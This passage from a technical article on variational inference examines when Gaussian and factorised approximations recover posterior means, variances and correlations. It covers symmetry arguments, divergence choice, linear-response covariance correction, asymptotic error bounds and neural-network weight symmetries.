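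Draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian nearly all lie at about the same distance from the centre, so the optimum depends only on the slope of the log target near that distance. Much of the variance of a Student-t comes from rare points much farther out, so the fit misses it.

For the same reason, the variance ratio understates how well the fitted intervals cover the target. At k = 3 in high dimensions, the fitted 95% interval for a single parameter still contains about 86% of the target's probability. As k approaches 2, this falls only to about 81%, even though the ratio of fitted to target variance goes to zero.

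The best fit can also overestimate the variance. Suppose a target in 50 dimensions mixes two Gaussians with the same centre, one with variance 1 and weight 0.6 and the other with variance 0.01 and weight 0.4. The target is spherical and strictly unimodal, so the theorem applies. But in this many dimensions, draws from the two components hardly overlap, and a single Gaussian can match only one of them. Matching the wide component gives a divergence of −log 0.6, about 0.51, and matching the narrow one gives −log 0.4, about 0.92. The best fit therefore has a variance close to 1, whereas the true variance is 0.604.

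Stacking n components of very different widths, with nearly equal weights and the widest slightly the heaviest, makes the fitted variance about n times the true variance. The two-component example also has a second local minimum, on the narrow component, where the fitted variance is less than 2% of the true one. The theorem allows this because, without log-concavity, it fixes S only up to a factor of γ² and does not guarantee that γ is unique. An optimiser that starts with a very narrow q may stop at that minimum, where the correlations are exactly right but the variance is far too small.

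### The same correlations, different variances

Margossian and colleagues' correlation theorem, like their theorem on the mean, holds for every f-divergence with strictly convex f. Changing the divergence changes only γ². In their example with a Student-t target and a full-covariance Gaussian family, every divergence they tried gave the exact correlations, but each gave a different variance.

For a two-dimensional Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom, the true covariance is 1.67 M. The forward KL matches the target's covariance, so it gives the same value, while the reverse KL gives 1.31 M, or 79% of the true variance. An analyst who can compute only the reverse KL cannot tell from the fit whether γ² is close to the right value.

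### What factorising does to the variances

A factorised approximation differs because S must be diagonal, so it can be proportional to M only if M is diagonal too. For a Gaussian target with covariance Σ, the fitted variances are vᵢ = 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ in any number of dimensions, as in the earlier two-weight example, because each vᵢ still appears in its own term of the reverse KL.

The quantity 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the variance of parameter i when all the others are held fixed. If a regression on the other parameters explains 81% of the variance of parameter i, the fit keeps the remaining 19%. The fit can never overstate a variance here because, by the law of total variance, the true variance is the average conditional variance, which the fit keeps, plus the variance of the conditional mean, which it drops. That dropped term is positive whenever parameter i is correlated with any other.

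Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, worked out the case where d variables all have variance 1 and the same correlation ρ. The fitted variance is

v = (1 − ρ)(1 + (d − 1)ρ) / (1 + (d − 2)ρ).

The ratio of approximate to true variance tends to 1 − ρ as d grows. At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.19 for two variables and 0.11 for ten, and it never falls below 0.10. So the first correlated neighbour causes most of the underestimation, and adding more variables with the same correlation shrinks each variance only slightly further.

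The fit underestimates the variance of sums of parameters much more severely. The true variance of the sum of d such variables is d(1 + (d − 1)ρ), which includes the positive correlations between them. The fit treats the variables as independent, so it gives only dv. *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (2023) defines the "uncertainty quantification fraction" as the smallest ratio of fitted to true variance over all linear combinations of the parameters. This fraction equals one over the largest eigenvalue of Cov_p Cov_q⁻¹. For equally correlated variables with ρ > 0, the sum has the smallest ratio. With ρ = 0.9 and d = 100, the fit retains about 10% of the variance of each variable but only 0.1% of the variance of their sum.

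The fit gives some combinations of variables too much variance. For the two variables correlated at 0.9, the difference has a true variance of 0.2, but the fit gives 0.38. So a factorised fit can understate the uncertainty in every parameter and still overstate the uncertainty in a quantity computed from them. Which error matters depends on how the model's output combines its parameters.

### Shrinkage and delinkage

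Entropy measures the overall spread of a distribution with one number, and it gives a more favourable picture of the factorised fit. For a Gaussian it is half the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance, plus a constant. Let C be the target's correlation matrix and let rᵢ = Σᵢᵢ/vᵢ be the factor by which the fit shrinks variance i. Margossian and Saul show that

H(p) − H(q) = ½ Σᵢ log rᵢ − ½ log(1/|C|).

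Both terms are non-negative. The first, shrinkage, is the entropy that q loses because its individual variances are too small. The second, delinkage, is the entropy that q gains by treating the variables as independent, since correlations confine p to a smaller volume. Shrinkage always outweighs delinkage, so q has too little entropy overall, but the two can nearly cancel.

The table follows the equally correlated case at ρ = 0.9.

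| Number of variables d | Share of each variance kept | Share of the variance of the sum kept | Entropy gap | Entropy gap per variable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 11.1% | 1.2% | 1.73 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 10.1% | 0.1% | 2.90 | 0.03 |

With 100 variables, the shrinkage term is 114.6 and the delinkage term is 111.7. The difference between them grows only as the logarithm of the number of variables, so the difference per variable goes to zero. However, every individual variance remains about ten times too small.

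For a Gaussian target, this entropy gap equals the minimised KL(q||p). A value of 0.03 per variable would be an excellent fit for someone who wants the entropy. Margossian and Saul point out that factorised approximations began in statistical physics, where the free energy is often the quantity of interest and the approximation becomes exact for some large systems. A Bayesian statistician who reports the uncertainty of individual parameters gets a much worse answer from the same optimum.

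The near-cancellation depends on the pattern of correlations. When Margossian and Saul gave ten variables random positions on a line and let the correlations decay with distance, the entropy gap was considerably larger. They also bounded the two terms using only d and the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of C. None of the inequalities is guaranteed to hold for non-Gaussian targets. On the posteriors they tested, the fitted variances were too small on average, but some were too large.

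### Why no factorised fit gets everything right

In *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, Margossian and colleagues prove that if the target's covariance matrix Σ is not diagonal, a factorised approximation can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty: the marginal variances Σᵢᵢ, the marginal precisions (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, and the generalised variance |Σ|, the determinant of Σ. A divergence that gives the correct variances must therefore get the precisions and the generalised variance wrong.

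The proof uses only facts about positive-definite matrices. Let Ψ be the diagonal covariance of q. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a positive-definite matrix is smaller than the product of its diagonal entries unless the matrix is diagonal. If q matches every marginal variance, then |Ψ| is the product of the Σᵢᵢ, which is larger than |Σ|. If q matches every marginal precision, applying the same inequality to Σ⁻¹ gives |Ψ| < |Σ|. And q cannot match both, because Σᵢᵢ(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is greater than 1 for any variable correlated with another.

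The theorem does not require p or q to be Gaussian, and it does not depend on the divergence, so neither a better optimiser nor a new objective can avoid it. The choice of divergence only determines which measure, if any, q matches correctly. For Gaussian targets, Margossian and colleagues worked out the outcome for the two KL divergences, the α-divergences between them (which they call Rényi divergences), and score-based divergences. Score-based divergences average the squared difference between the slopes of log q and log p, under q in the reverse version and under p in the forward version. The results for two variables with correlation 0.9 are as follows.

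| Objective | Each variance | Each precision | Generalised variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 1 | 5.26 | 0.19 |
| Score-based, reverse | 0.10 | 9.53 | 0.01 |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 5.26 | 0.04 |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.19 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-based, forward | 1.81 | 0.55 | 3.28 |

Reverse KL matches the precisions and forward KL matches the variances. Among the α-divergences between them, exactly one value of α matches the generalised variance, and therefore the entropy. For two variables that value is ½ whatever their correlation, but it changes with the number of variables. For ten variables with a common correlation of 0.9, it is about 0.74. An analyst would have to know Σ to choose it.

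Margossian and colleagues prove that the rows have the same order for every Gaussian target with correlated variables. As you move down the table, no fitted variance decreases and at least one increases. The variance also rises with α between the two KL divergences.

The score-based objectives can fail completely once there are three variables. Suppose the first has correlation 0.78 with each of the other two, which have correlation 0.3 with each other. The forward version then gives the first variable an infinite variance, and the reverse version gives it a variance of zero. The KL divergences never produce infinite or zero variances on a Gaussian target.

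The ordering is less reliable on other targets. Margossian and colleagues tested it on six, one of them Gaussian. The entropies followed the predicted order on all six, but the variances on only three. The objectives that produce larger variances are also harder to minimise, because random estimates of an α-divergence and its gradient become very noisy in high dimensions and as α approaches 1.

### Recovering the covariances by linear response

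The impossibility theorem concerns the covariance matrix of q itself, so it does not rule out computing a better covariance from the fit another way. *Linear Response Methods for Accurate Covariance Estimates from Mean Field Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2015) does this with an idea from statistical physics. The method relies on the means, which are often accurate even when the variances are not.

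Tilt the posterior slightly by multiplying it by exp(tᵀw) and renormalising, and call the result p_t. The mean of p_t moves as t changes, and a standard identity gives the rate at t = 0:

d E_{p_t}[w] / dt = Cov_p(w).

The covariance is the sensitivity of the mean to a tilt. If variational inference gives accurate means for the tilted posteriors, the sensitivity of its fitted means accurately estimates the covariance. This estimate can be non-zero even between parameters that q treats as independent, because tilting the posterior along one parameter shifts the fitted means of the others.

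There is no need to refit the model for each tilt. Differentiating the optimality condition gives the estimate directly. Let V be the covariance of q, and let H contain the second derivatives of E_q[log p] with respect to the moments that describe q. Then

Σ̂ = (I − VH)⁻¹V = (V⁻¹ − H)⁻¹.

In the two-variable example, the diagonal entries of V⁻¹ are 5.26. For the two means, H has zeros on the diagonal and 4.74 off the diagonal, which is the coefficient of the product of the means in E_q[log p]. The difference V⁻¹ − H is the target's precision matrix. Inverting it gives variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, which recovers the exact covariance matrix from a fit with variances of 0.19 and no correlation. The same holds for every Gaussian target, as Giordano and colleagues prove, because a tilted Gaussian is still Gaussian and a factorised fit gets its mean exactly right.

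Outside the Gaussian case, the theorems on symmetric targets do not supply the condition that linear response needs. They guarantee the mean at t = 0, but linear response depends on how the mean changes with t, and tilting a symmetric density generally makes it asymmetric. For a Student-t, the tilted density does not exist, because exp(tᵀw) grows faster than the tails fall.

Linear response also cannot correct the factor γ² for an elliptical target, because it corrects errors caused by factorising, not errors caused by having the wrong tails. With a full-covariance Gaussian family, the best S satisfies S⁻¹ = −E_q[∇² log p]. When the target is even, the sensitivity of the fitted mean is the inverse of that same average, so the linear response estimate is S again. For a high-dimensional Student-t target with 3 degrees of freedom, it would therefore give a third of the true variance, as the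 original fit does.

Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, extended the method to general variational families and compared it with long MCMC runs. The method gave accurate standard deviations for most parameters, but in a model of animal survival the fitted means were somewhat off and some of the corrected standard deviations were also wrong. They knew of no practical way to check the condition on the means numerically except by comparing with MCMC or another slow, accurate method.

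Most of the computation goes into solving a linear system with one row for every variational parameter. If the system is dense, the solving time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. In many statistical models the system is sparse, because parameters attached to different data points do not interact directly. When forming the matrix is impractical, an iterative solver can use matrix-vector products alone, but it has to run again for each quantity of interest.

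The method also requires a true optimum of the objective. Giordano and colleagues found that the stochastic gradient optimiser in standard software did not get close enough, even with many random draws. They therefore fixed a set of draws, ten in their examples, and minimised the resulting deterministic objective with a second-order method.

This was still much faster than MCMC sampling. On a logistic regression with 61,895 advertising clicks and a separate effect for each of 5,000 advertisers, the variational fit took 57 seconds. Adding the corrected covariances for the five main coefficients brought the total to 104 seconds, and including all the advertiser effects brought it to 553. MCMC took 21,066 seconds, almost six hours.

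The advantage was smaller for models without such sparse structure. On four models of moderate size, linear response was about five times faster than MCMC, and Giordano and colleagues expected this advantage to shrink for models with thousands of parameters. A factorised Gaussian over a million network weights has two million variational parameters, so the full matrix would have 4 × 10^12 entries. At that size, an iterative solver could compute the variances of a few quantities, but computing the whole covariance matrix would be impractical.

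## When the symmetry is only approximate

Real posteriors are almost never exactly symmetric. A posterior multiplies a prior by a likelihood, and even when both are symmetric they usually have different centres, so the product is asymmetric unless both are Gaussian. The likelihood can be asymmetric for the same reason, since it is itself a product of one factor per observation. Margossian and Saul give an example with three observations from a Cauchy, Laplace or logistic distribution with unknown centre. The observations −1, 0 and 1 give a symmetric likelihood, while −1, 0 and 20 give an asymmetric one.

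Posteriors tend to be nearly symmetric when there is very little data or a great deal of it. With very little data the posterior resembles the prior, which is often symmetric, and with a great deal it usually resembles a Gaussian. Margossian and Saul show both cases in a logistic regression with three coefficients. With no data and with 128 examples, the fitted mean of one coefficient agreed with a long MCMC run. With four examples, the posterior was visibly skewed and the fitted mean was inaccurate.

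### Measuring asymmetry by reflection

To put a number on the asymmetry, Margossian and Saul take a draw w from the posterior, reflect it through the posterior mean μ to get w′ = 2μ − w, and compare the log densities at the two points:

ε(w) = |log p(w) − log p(w′)| / |log p(w)|.

This ratio is zero at every w when the density is even. The reported value, ε₉₀, is its 90th percentile over many draws. The ratio depends on the units of the parameters, because rescaling a parameter adds a constant to log p, so ε₉₀ ranks targets only roughly.

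They computed ε₉₀ for eight targets and used the statistical software Stan to fit a full-covariance Gaussian to each by minimizing the reverse KL. The reference samples came from an MCMC run of 20,000 iterations. They divided the error in each mean by the posterior standard deviation or the absolute posterior mean, whichever was larger. The table gives averages over all parameters, with absolute errors for correlations and relative errors for covariances.

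| Target | Parameters | ε₉₀ | Mean error | Correlation error | Covariance error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student-t | 2 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| Disease map of Finnish counties | 102 | 0.0009 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 5.29 |
| Binomial regression on falcon broods | 3 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 6.71 |
| Eight schools, non-centred | 10 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 1.01 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 2 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 23.40 |
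| Sparse regression on gene data | 305 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 8.30 |
| Eight schools, centred | 10 | 29.31 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Crescent | 2 | 93.48 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.40 |

Mean errors are generally larger for more asymmetric targets, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across the eight targets. The Student-t target is exactly symmetric, so its error of 0.014 must come from the optimiser and the finite samples. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 elsewhere in the column therefore mean little.

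Two neighbouring rows do not follow the trend. The non-centred eight-schools model and the Gaussian mixture have almost the same asymmetry, 0.50 and 0.54, but the mixture's mean error is 65 times larger. The mixture has peaks at about −1 and 3 in each coordinate. A Gaussian fitted to only one peak would have an error of about 0.8 on this scale, so the actual fit evidently spans both peaks but is still off-centre.

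The crescent has the highest asymmetry but only a moderate error, because the error is averaged over two coordinates and nearly all of it is in the second. The second coordinate depends on the square of the first, so the target is symmetric in the first, and the fit gets the first coordinate's mean right. The falcon model is nearly even-symmetric, yet its correlations are off by 0.10, about as much as in the centred eight-schools model. This can happen because the theorem on correlations needs elliptical symmetry, which ε₉₀ does not measure.

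### One model in several coordinates

The two eight-schools rows describe the same statistical model. Eight schools ran a preparation programme for a standardised test, and each has an unknown true effect θᵢ. The centred version treats the θᵢ as parameters, with a common mean m and a spread e^τ that are also unknown. The non-centred version writes

θᵢ = m + e^τ ηᵢ

and infers the standardised effects ηᵢ instead. The prior makes ηᵢ independent of τ, which removes the funnel shape. A third option is to integrate the θᵢ out, fit only m and τ, and recover the θᵢ afterwards.

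Margossian and colleagues compared these three versions for three hierarchical models. They used the absolute gap a(w) = |log p(w) − log p(w′)|, so their scores are not comparable with ε₉₀. (They print the reflected point as μ − w, presumably a slip for 2μ − w.) A gap of 3.57 means the densities at the two points differ by a factor of about 35. For elliptical symmetry, they replaced the reflection with a random move along the ellipse through w defined by the posterior covariance. The table lists the 90th percentiles, a₉₀ for even asymmetry and b₉₀ for elliptical asymmetry.

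| Target | Version | a₉₀ | b₉₀ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student-t | – | 0 | 0 |
| Crescent, 3 parameters | – | 29.36 | 29.36 |
| Funnel, 4 parameters | – | 112.53 | 112.53 |
| Eight schools | centred | 285.36 | 92.63 |
| | non-centred | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| | effects integrated out | 3.27 | 1.07 |
| Disease map | centred | 231,840 | 80,091 |
| | non-centred | 137.26 | 71.75 |
| | effects integrated out | 2.22 | 0.61 |
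| Gene data | centred | 220,493 | 64,958 |
| | non-centred | 154.41 | 104.38 |
| | effects integrated out | 785.33 | 844.63 |

The two scores are identical for the crescent, and also for the funnel. This would be a strange coincidence, since the scores compare different points, so one column may contain copied values.

Non-centring cut a₉₀ by a factor of about 80 in the eight-schools model and by more than 1,000 in the disease map and the gene model. Integrating out the effects lowered a₉₀ further for eight schools and the disease map, but raised it from 154 to 785 in the gene model. The integration in the gene model is only approximate, and in about 7.5% of draws the density could not be evaluated at the reflected point. Margossian and colleagues dropped those draws, so the 785 is uncertain.

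The fitted means were generally better for the more symmetric targets. For the crescent and disease models, the means were also better along the coordinates in which the prior is symmetric. Margossian and colleagues compared the errors with 0.1 posterior standard deviations, the typical error of an average over 100 independent draws.

In the earlier experiment, non-centring cut the average mean error from 0.68 to 0.004, but part of this comparison is between different quantities, θᵢ in one case and ηᵢ in the other. Getting the mean of θᵢ from the non-centred fit requires averaging m + e^τ ηᵢ, which depends on the fit's variances and correlations as well as its means. The mean of the between-group spread, e^τ, also depends on the variance of τ, but both experiments scored the mean of τ. In the simple funnel worked out earlier, the best Gaussian has the right mean for τ but a variance of 1/3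 instead of 1, so it gives e^τ a mean of 1.18 instead of 1.65.

Non-centring also doesn't suit every data set. When each group has a lot of data, the likelihood constrains θᵢ tightly, so ηᵢ = (θᵢ − m)/e^τ has to change whenever τ does. This creates a new dependence between ηᵢ and τ. Margossian and colleagues expect the centred version to do better in some of these cases.

The funnel is the outlier in the second experiment. Its a₉₀ is 112.53, yet the fit recovered even the mean of τ. One reflected point shows why the score is so high. In the simple funnel, the point τ = 1.5, θ = 4.5 is one conditional standard deviation from the centre. Reflection sends it to τ = −1.5, θ = −4.5, where the conditional standard deviation is only 0.22. The reflected point is therefore 20 conditional standard deviations from the centre, and its log density is lower by about 198. Such gaps dominate the score but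 do not affect the fitted mean.

### Why these scores do not bound the error

None of the papers on symmetry proves a bound on the error of the mean in terms of measured asymmetry. Margossian and Saul proposed the problem for future work, and Margossian and colleagues later wrote that their proof techniques do not immediately extend to it. Marks and colleagues also leave approximate symmetry as an open problem. As of late 2026, no later paper appears to have proved such a bound.

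A crude bound does follow from the gradient argument for exact symmetry if the target is strongly log-concave, meaning that −log p has curvature of at least some α > 0 in every direction. For a fixed scale matrix, KL(q_ν||p) then also has curvature of at least α as a function of ν. Let ν* be the fitted mean and let g be the gradient at the true mean μ. Since the gradient is zero at ν*,

‖ν* − μ‖ ≤ ‖g‖ / α, with g = −½ E_q[ ∇log p(μ + ζ) + ∇log p(μ − ζ) ],

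where ζ is again the displacement from the centre of q. When p is even, g is zero.

The relevant asymmetry is in the slopes of log p, averaged over the approximation, and positive and negative contributions can cancel. The published scores instead use absolute differences in height at points drawn from the target. The bound cannot be used as a diagnostic because computing g requires the true mean. It also does not apply to the funnel or most hierarchical models, which are not log-concave.

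### A small skew added to a Gaussian

More can be said when the posterior is close to a Gaussian. Suppose that

log p(w) = −½ wᵀΣ⁻¹w + δ h(w) + constant,

where h is an odd function and δ is small. For any smooth density that vanishes far out, the average slope of log p under p is zero, because it equals the integral of ∇p. Here this gives Σ⁻¹E_p[w] = δ E_p[∇h], so the true mean is

E_p[w] = δ Σ E_p[∇h].

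The optimality condition for the fitted mean ν is that the average slope of log p under q is zero. By the same algebra,

ν = δ Σ E_q[∇h].

Both formulas are exact and differ only in the distribution used for the average. As δ goes to 0, the target and a full-covariance fit tend to the same Gaussian, with covariance Σ, so the fit's mean is right to first order in δ. Changing the sign of δ reflects the target through the origin, which changes the sign of both means. The error can therefore contain only odd powers of δ, and its leading term is of order δ³.

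A factorised fit tends to a different Gaussian, with variances 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ and no correlations, so its mean is generally wrong already at first order. For example, suppose two parameters have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and h = −w₁³/6, cut off far out so that the density can be normalised. Then ∇h = (−w₁²/2, 0). The average of w₁² is 1 under the target and 0.19 under the factorised fit, so the target's mean for w₁ shifts by −0.5δ, but the fit's mean shifts by only −0.095δ. The second row of the table uses h = −w₁²w₂/2, whose gradient also involves the product w₁w₂.

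| Odd term h | True shift of (w₁, w₂) | Full Gaussian fit | Factorised fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −w₁³/6 | (−0.50δ, −0.45δ) | the same | (−0.095δ, −0.086δ) |
| −w₁²w₂/2 | (−1.35δ, −1.31δ) | the same | (−0.086δ, −0.095δ) |

In both cases the peak of the density stays at the origin. The factorised fit moves only 19% of the way from the peak to the mean in the first case and about 7% in the second. In the second case it also misses the correlation between w₁ and w₂.

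In the first case, δ is the size of the skewness of w₁. A skewness of −0.2 moves the mean by 0.1 standard deviations, of which the factorised fit misses 0.08. This error is small compared with the error in the variance, which the fit underestimates by a factor of five.

The calculation also suggests why the two similar scores in the first experiment had such different errors. That experiment fitted full-covariance Gaussians, which work well on moderately skewed targets. The non-centred eight-schools posterior may be close enough to a Gaussian for this to apply, but a target with two separate peaks is not a small perturbation of a Gaussian.

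### Posteriors with many observations

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why posteriors become nearly Gaussian as data accumulate. With n independent observations, write the posterior as e^(−n v(w)), where v is the average negative log-likelihood plus a prior term divided by n. If v has a single lowest point w*, most of the posterior's mass lies within a distance of about 1/√n from it. For one parameter, let x be the distance from w* in units of the approximate posterior standard deviation. Then

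n v = constant + x²/2 + c₃x³/(6√n) + c₄x⁴/(24n) + …,

where c₃ and c₄ come from the third and fourth derivatives of v. As n grows, only the quadratic term survives, and it describes a Gaussian. The theorem assumes a smooth model, a fixed number of parameters that the data can identify, and a prior that is positive near w*. The cubic term acts as the odd perturbation above, with δ proportional to 1/√n.

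The theorem describes a limit and gives no error bound at finite n. *On the Approximation Accuracy of Gaussian Variational Inference* (Katsevich and Rigollet, 2023; published in the Annals of Statistics, 2024) gives error bounds for full-covariance Gaussian fits under three assumptions.

- v has a unique lowest point, with positive curvature in every direction.
- The third and fourth derivatives of v, measured relative to that curvature, are bounded near the lowest point by a₃ and a₄ and grow at most polynomially away from it. With r = d/√n for d parameters, a₃r must be below a certain constant smaller than 1, and a₃r + a₄r² must be at most 1.
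- v grows at least linearly away from its lowest point.

The bounds are as follows, up to constant factors.

| Quantity | Bound on the error | Rate if a₃ and a₄ are fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of any region (total variation) | a₃r + a₄r² | d/√n |
| Probability of a region symmetric about the fitted mean | (a₃² + a₄)r² | d²/n |
| Covariance, relative to the fitted covariance | (a₃² + a₄)r² | d²/n |
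| Mean, in fitted standard deviations | (a₃³ + a₃a₄)r³ + a₄²r⁴ | (d/√n)³ |

The cubic rate for the mean agrees with the δ³ found above. In Katsevich and Rigollet's proof, the accuracy comes from the fact that, at the optimum, the average slope of the log posterior under q is zero and its average curvature matches that of q. What remains of the log posterior after subtracting this Gaussian part is therefore uncorrelated, under q, with every linear or quadratic function of the parameters, so its leading effect does not change the mean or the covariance.

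The Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the posterior's peak and matches the curvature there, estimates the mean less accurately than the variational fit does. Its mean error is of order d/√n, although its total variation and covariance errors have the same rates as those of the variational fit. Katsevich and Rigollet checked this on logistic regressions with two parameters and between 100 and 1,000 observations. The unscaled error of the mean fell as n to the power −2.02 for the variational fit and −1.04 for Laplace, against predictions of −2 and −1. The covariance error fell as n to the power −2.12 for the variational fit and −2.09 for Laplace.

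These bounds contain unspecified constants, so they do not give the error for a particular data set. When v is not convex, the bounds apply to a solution of the optimality conditions near the posterior's highest peak, and Katsevich and Rigollet did not prove that this solution minimises the reverse KL. Their bounds also cover only full-covariance fits, and they described the accuracy of factorised Gaussians as unknown. The first-order calculation shows that a factorised fit cannot generally match the cubic rate, because its mean error is of order 1/√n standard deviations, no better than Laplace. *Extending Mean-Field Variational Inference via Entropic Regularization* (2024) summarises existing guarantees for factorised fits when the dimension grows with the data. These guarantees require either bounded parameters or a log-concave likelihood and prior.

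### When parameters outnumber the data

If d is at least n, then r = d/√n is at least √n, and the conditions hold only if a₃ is below 1/√n and a₄ is at most 1/n. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples, r is about 4,500. If a₃ were 1, the conditions would require more than d² examples, which is a trillion for this network.

The conditions can still hold when v is almost exactly quadratic. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise of known variance, a₃ and a₄ are zero and d can take any value, but the posterior is already Gaussian.

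Logistic regression is a fairer test. Suppose that the n inputs are orthogonal vectors of squared length R, which is roughly true of random inputs in very high dimensions, and give each weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ. The log-odds that the model assigns to a training example then have prior variance R/λ. The third derivative of log(1 + e^t) reaches 0.096 and its second derivative is at most ¼. Along the direction of one input, this makes a₃ at least 0.096√n / (¼ + λ/R)^(3/2), so the condition on a₃r requires

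(¼ + λ/R)^(3/2) > 0.096 d.

The sample size cancels out. For a million weights, λ/R must exceed about 2,100, so the prior standard deviation of each log-odds is below 0.022. With a prior that tight, training on an example moves its predicted probability from 50% to at most about 50.006%, so the conditions hold only if the model learns almost nothing.

The fit can be good even when these conditions fail. If we loosen the prior in the same example so that each log-odds has a prior standard deviation of 1, the posterior splits into separate one-dimensional problems, one for each training example, plus directions in which it equals the prior. For a training example with a positive label, the true posterior mean of the log-odds and the mean of the Gaussian fit are both 0.413. The means can therefore be accurate far outside the range of the theorem, although small errors of shape in tens of thousands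 of directions can still add up to a large total variation distance.

That example is unusually easy because it is log-concave and has no interactions between directions. In harder models, more data does not necessarily make the posterior Gaussian if the number of parameters also grows. *Gaussian Comparison Theorems for High-Dimensional Posterior Inference* (2026) notes that posteriors in this regime may remain highly non-Gaussian and multimodal, and may change abruptly as the signal strength or sample size varies.

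A neural network with hidden layers fails Katsevich and Rigollet's first assumption no matter how much data it has. Under the usual priors, swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves v unchanged, so a lowest point where the two units differ has an equally low copy elsewhere.

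## The symmetries neural networks really have

Several changes to a network's weights, such as swapping two hidden units, leave its function unchanged. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the function, so it has all of these symmetries, and the posterior keeps those that the prior shares. The theorems on the mean and the correlations assume reflection or elliptical symmetry about one centre. Networks have other symmetries, which make the exact posterior mean useless as a setting of the weights and usually give the reverse KL many equally good minimisers, whereas the theorems require a single one.

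### Changes that leave the function alone

The most common symmetry is permutation. Moving a hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together to another position in its layer only changes the order of the terms in the sum passed to the next layer. A layer of h units has h! orderings, or about 9 × 10^157 for 100 units, and the total for a network is the product of the counts for its hidden layers.

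Other symmetries depend on the activation function. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so multiplying its bias and incoming weights by any c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c also leaves the output unchanged.

Attention heads and low-rank adapters contain products of matrices, which have a larger set of symmetries. A head scores a pair of tokens x and x′ by xᵀW_QᵀW_K x′, so replacing W_Q by GW_Q and W_K by G⁻ᵀW_K leaves the score unchanged for any invertible matrix G. (Rotary position encodings allow fewer choices of G.) The product of the head's value and output matrices has the same kind of symmetry. A low-rank adapter adds BA to a frozen weight matrix, and BA = (BG⁻¹)(GA). Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, work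 with this symmetry in deep linear networks, which are plain products of weight matrices.

Under the usual prior, the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and a common variance. Its density depends only on the sum of the squared weights, so it is invariant under permutations, sign flips and orthogonal G, but not under rescaling or a general G.

| Part of the network | Change that leaves the function alone | Does the Gaussian prior keep it? | Exact posterior mean |
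| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any hidden layer | reorder the units | yes | the same for every unit |
| tanh unit | flip the signs of its weights | yes | zero |
| ReLU unit | incoming × c, outgoing ÷ c | no | not fixed by this change |
| Query and key matrices | GW_Q and G⁻ᵀW_K | for orthogonal G | zero |
| Adapter factors | BG⁻¹ and GA | for orthogonal G | zero |

### The exact posterior mean

The last column follows from the symmetry between hidden units. Let ωᵢ be the list of all weights attached to hidden unit i. Swapping units i and j in the same layer leaves the posterior unchanged, so ωᵢ and ωⱼ have the same distribution and therefore the same mean. Every unit in a layer thus has identical weights at the exact posterior mean, and all the units in a 1,000-unit layer compute the same number.

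Sign flips also force the posterior means of an adapter's factors, B and A, to be exactly zero when both have zero-mean priors. This is because (−B)(−A) = BA, so the posterior gives (B, A) and (−B, −A) the same density. Setting both factors to their means gives back the pretrained model with no fine-tuning. The average update E[BA] can still be far from zero, because it depends on how B and A vary together. The argument fails if A is held fixed, or if the prior is centred on an already trained adapter.

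A method that recovered these means exactly would not be useful. In practice, a good fit to a network does not recover them, because it settles near one copy of a solution. Every reordering of the network's units then gives an equally good fit, so the best factorised fit is not unique, as Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*. The exception is a fit that the symmetries leave unchanged, such as one centred at zero. If that fit is the only minimiser, the theorem of Marks and colleagues applies and the fit recovers these means exactly.

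### A scale that the fit does recover

The prior breaks rescaling symmetry, but rescaling still fixes something about the weights. Take a ReLU network without biases, in which layer l has d_l weights with prior variance τ_l², and let ‖W_l‖² be the sum of its squared weights. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, prove that the exact posterior satisfies

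E‖W_l‖² / τ_l² − E‖W_{l+1}‖² / τ_{l+1}² = d_l − d_{l+1}.

Under the prior, the two terms on the left are d_l and d_{l+1}. The data can therefore change both terms but not the difference between them.

A Gaussian fit by reverse KL satisfies the same identity, even if it is factorised. Multiplying layer l by e^t and layer l + 1 by e^(−t) doesn't change the network's function, so the expected log-likelihood stays the same, while the entropy of q changes by t(d_l − d_{l+1}). At a stationary point, the derivative of the ELBO with respect to t is zero, and writing that out gives the identity. The argument doesn't need a unique minimiser, so this identity about scale holds exactly at every local optimum, but it gives no information about what the network predicts.

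### Two weights, worked in full

The smallest network with a sign-flip symmetry has two weights and the output ab. It is also a rank-one adapter for a 1 × 1 matrix. With n observations of ab, noise variance σ² and standard normal priors, the log posterior is

log p(a, b | D) = −λ(ab − c)²/2 − (a² + b²)/2 + constant,

where λ = n/σ² and c is the average observation, taken here to be positive. The posterior mean of (a, b) is (0, 0) for every λ and c.

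Let q make a and b independent Gaussians with means m_a and m_b and a shared variance s². Up to constants, the reverse KL is

(λ/2)[ (m_a² + s²)(m_b² + s²) − 2c m_a m_b ] + (m_a² + m_b²)/2 + s² − log s².

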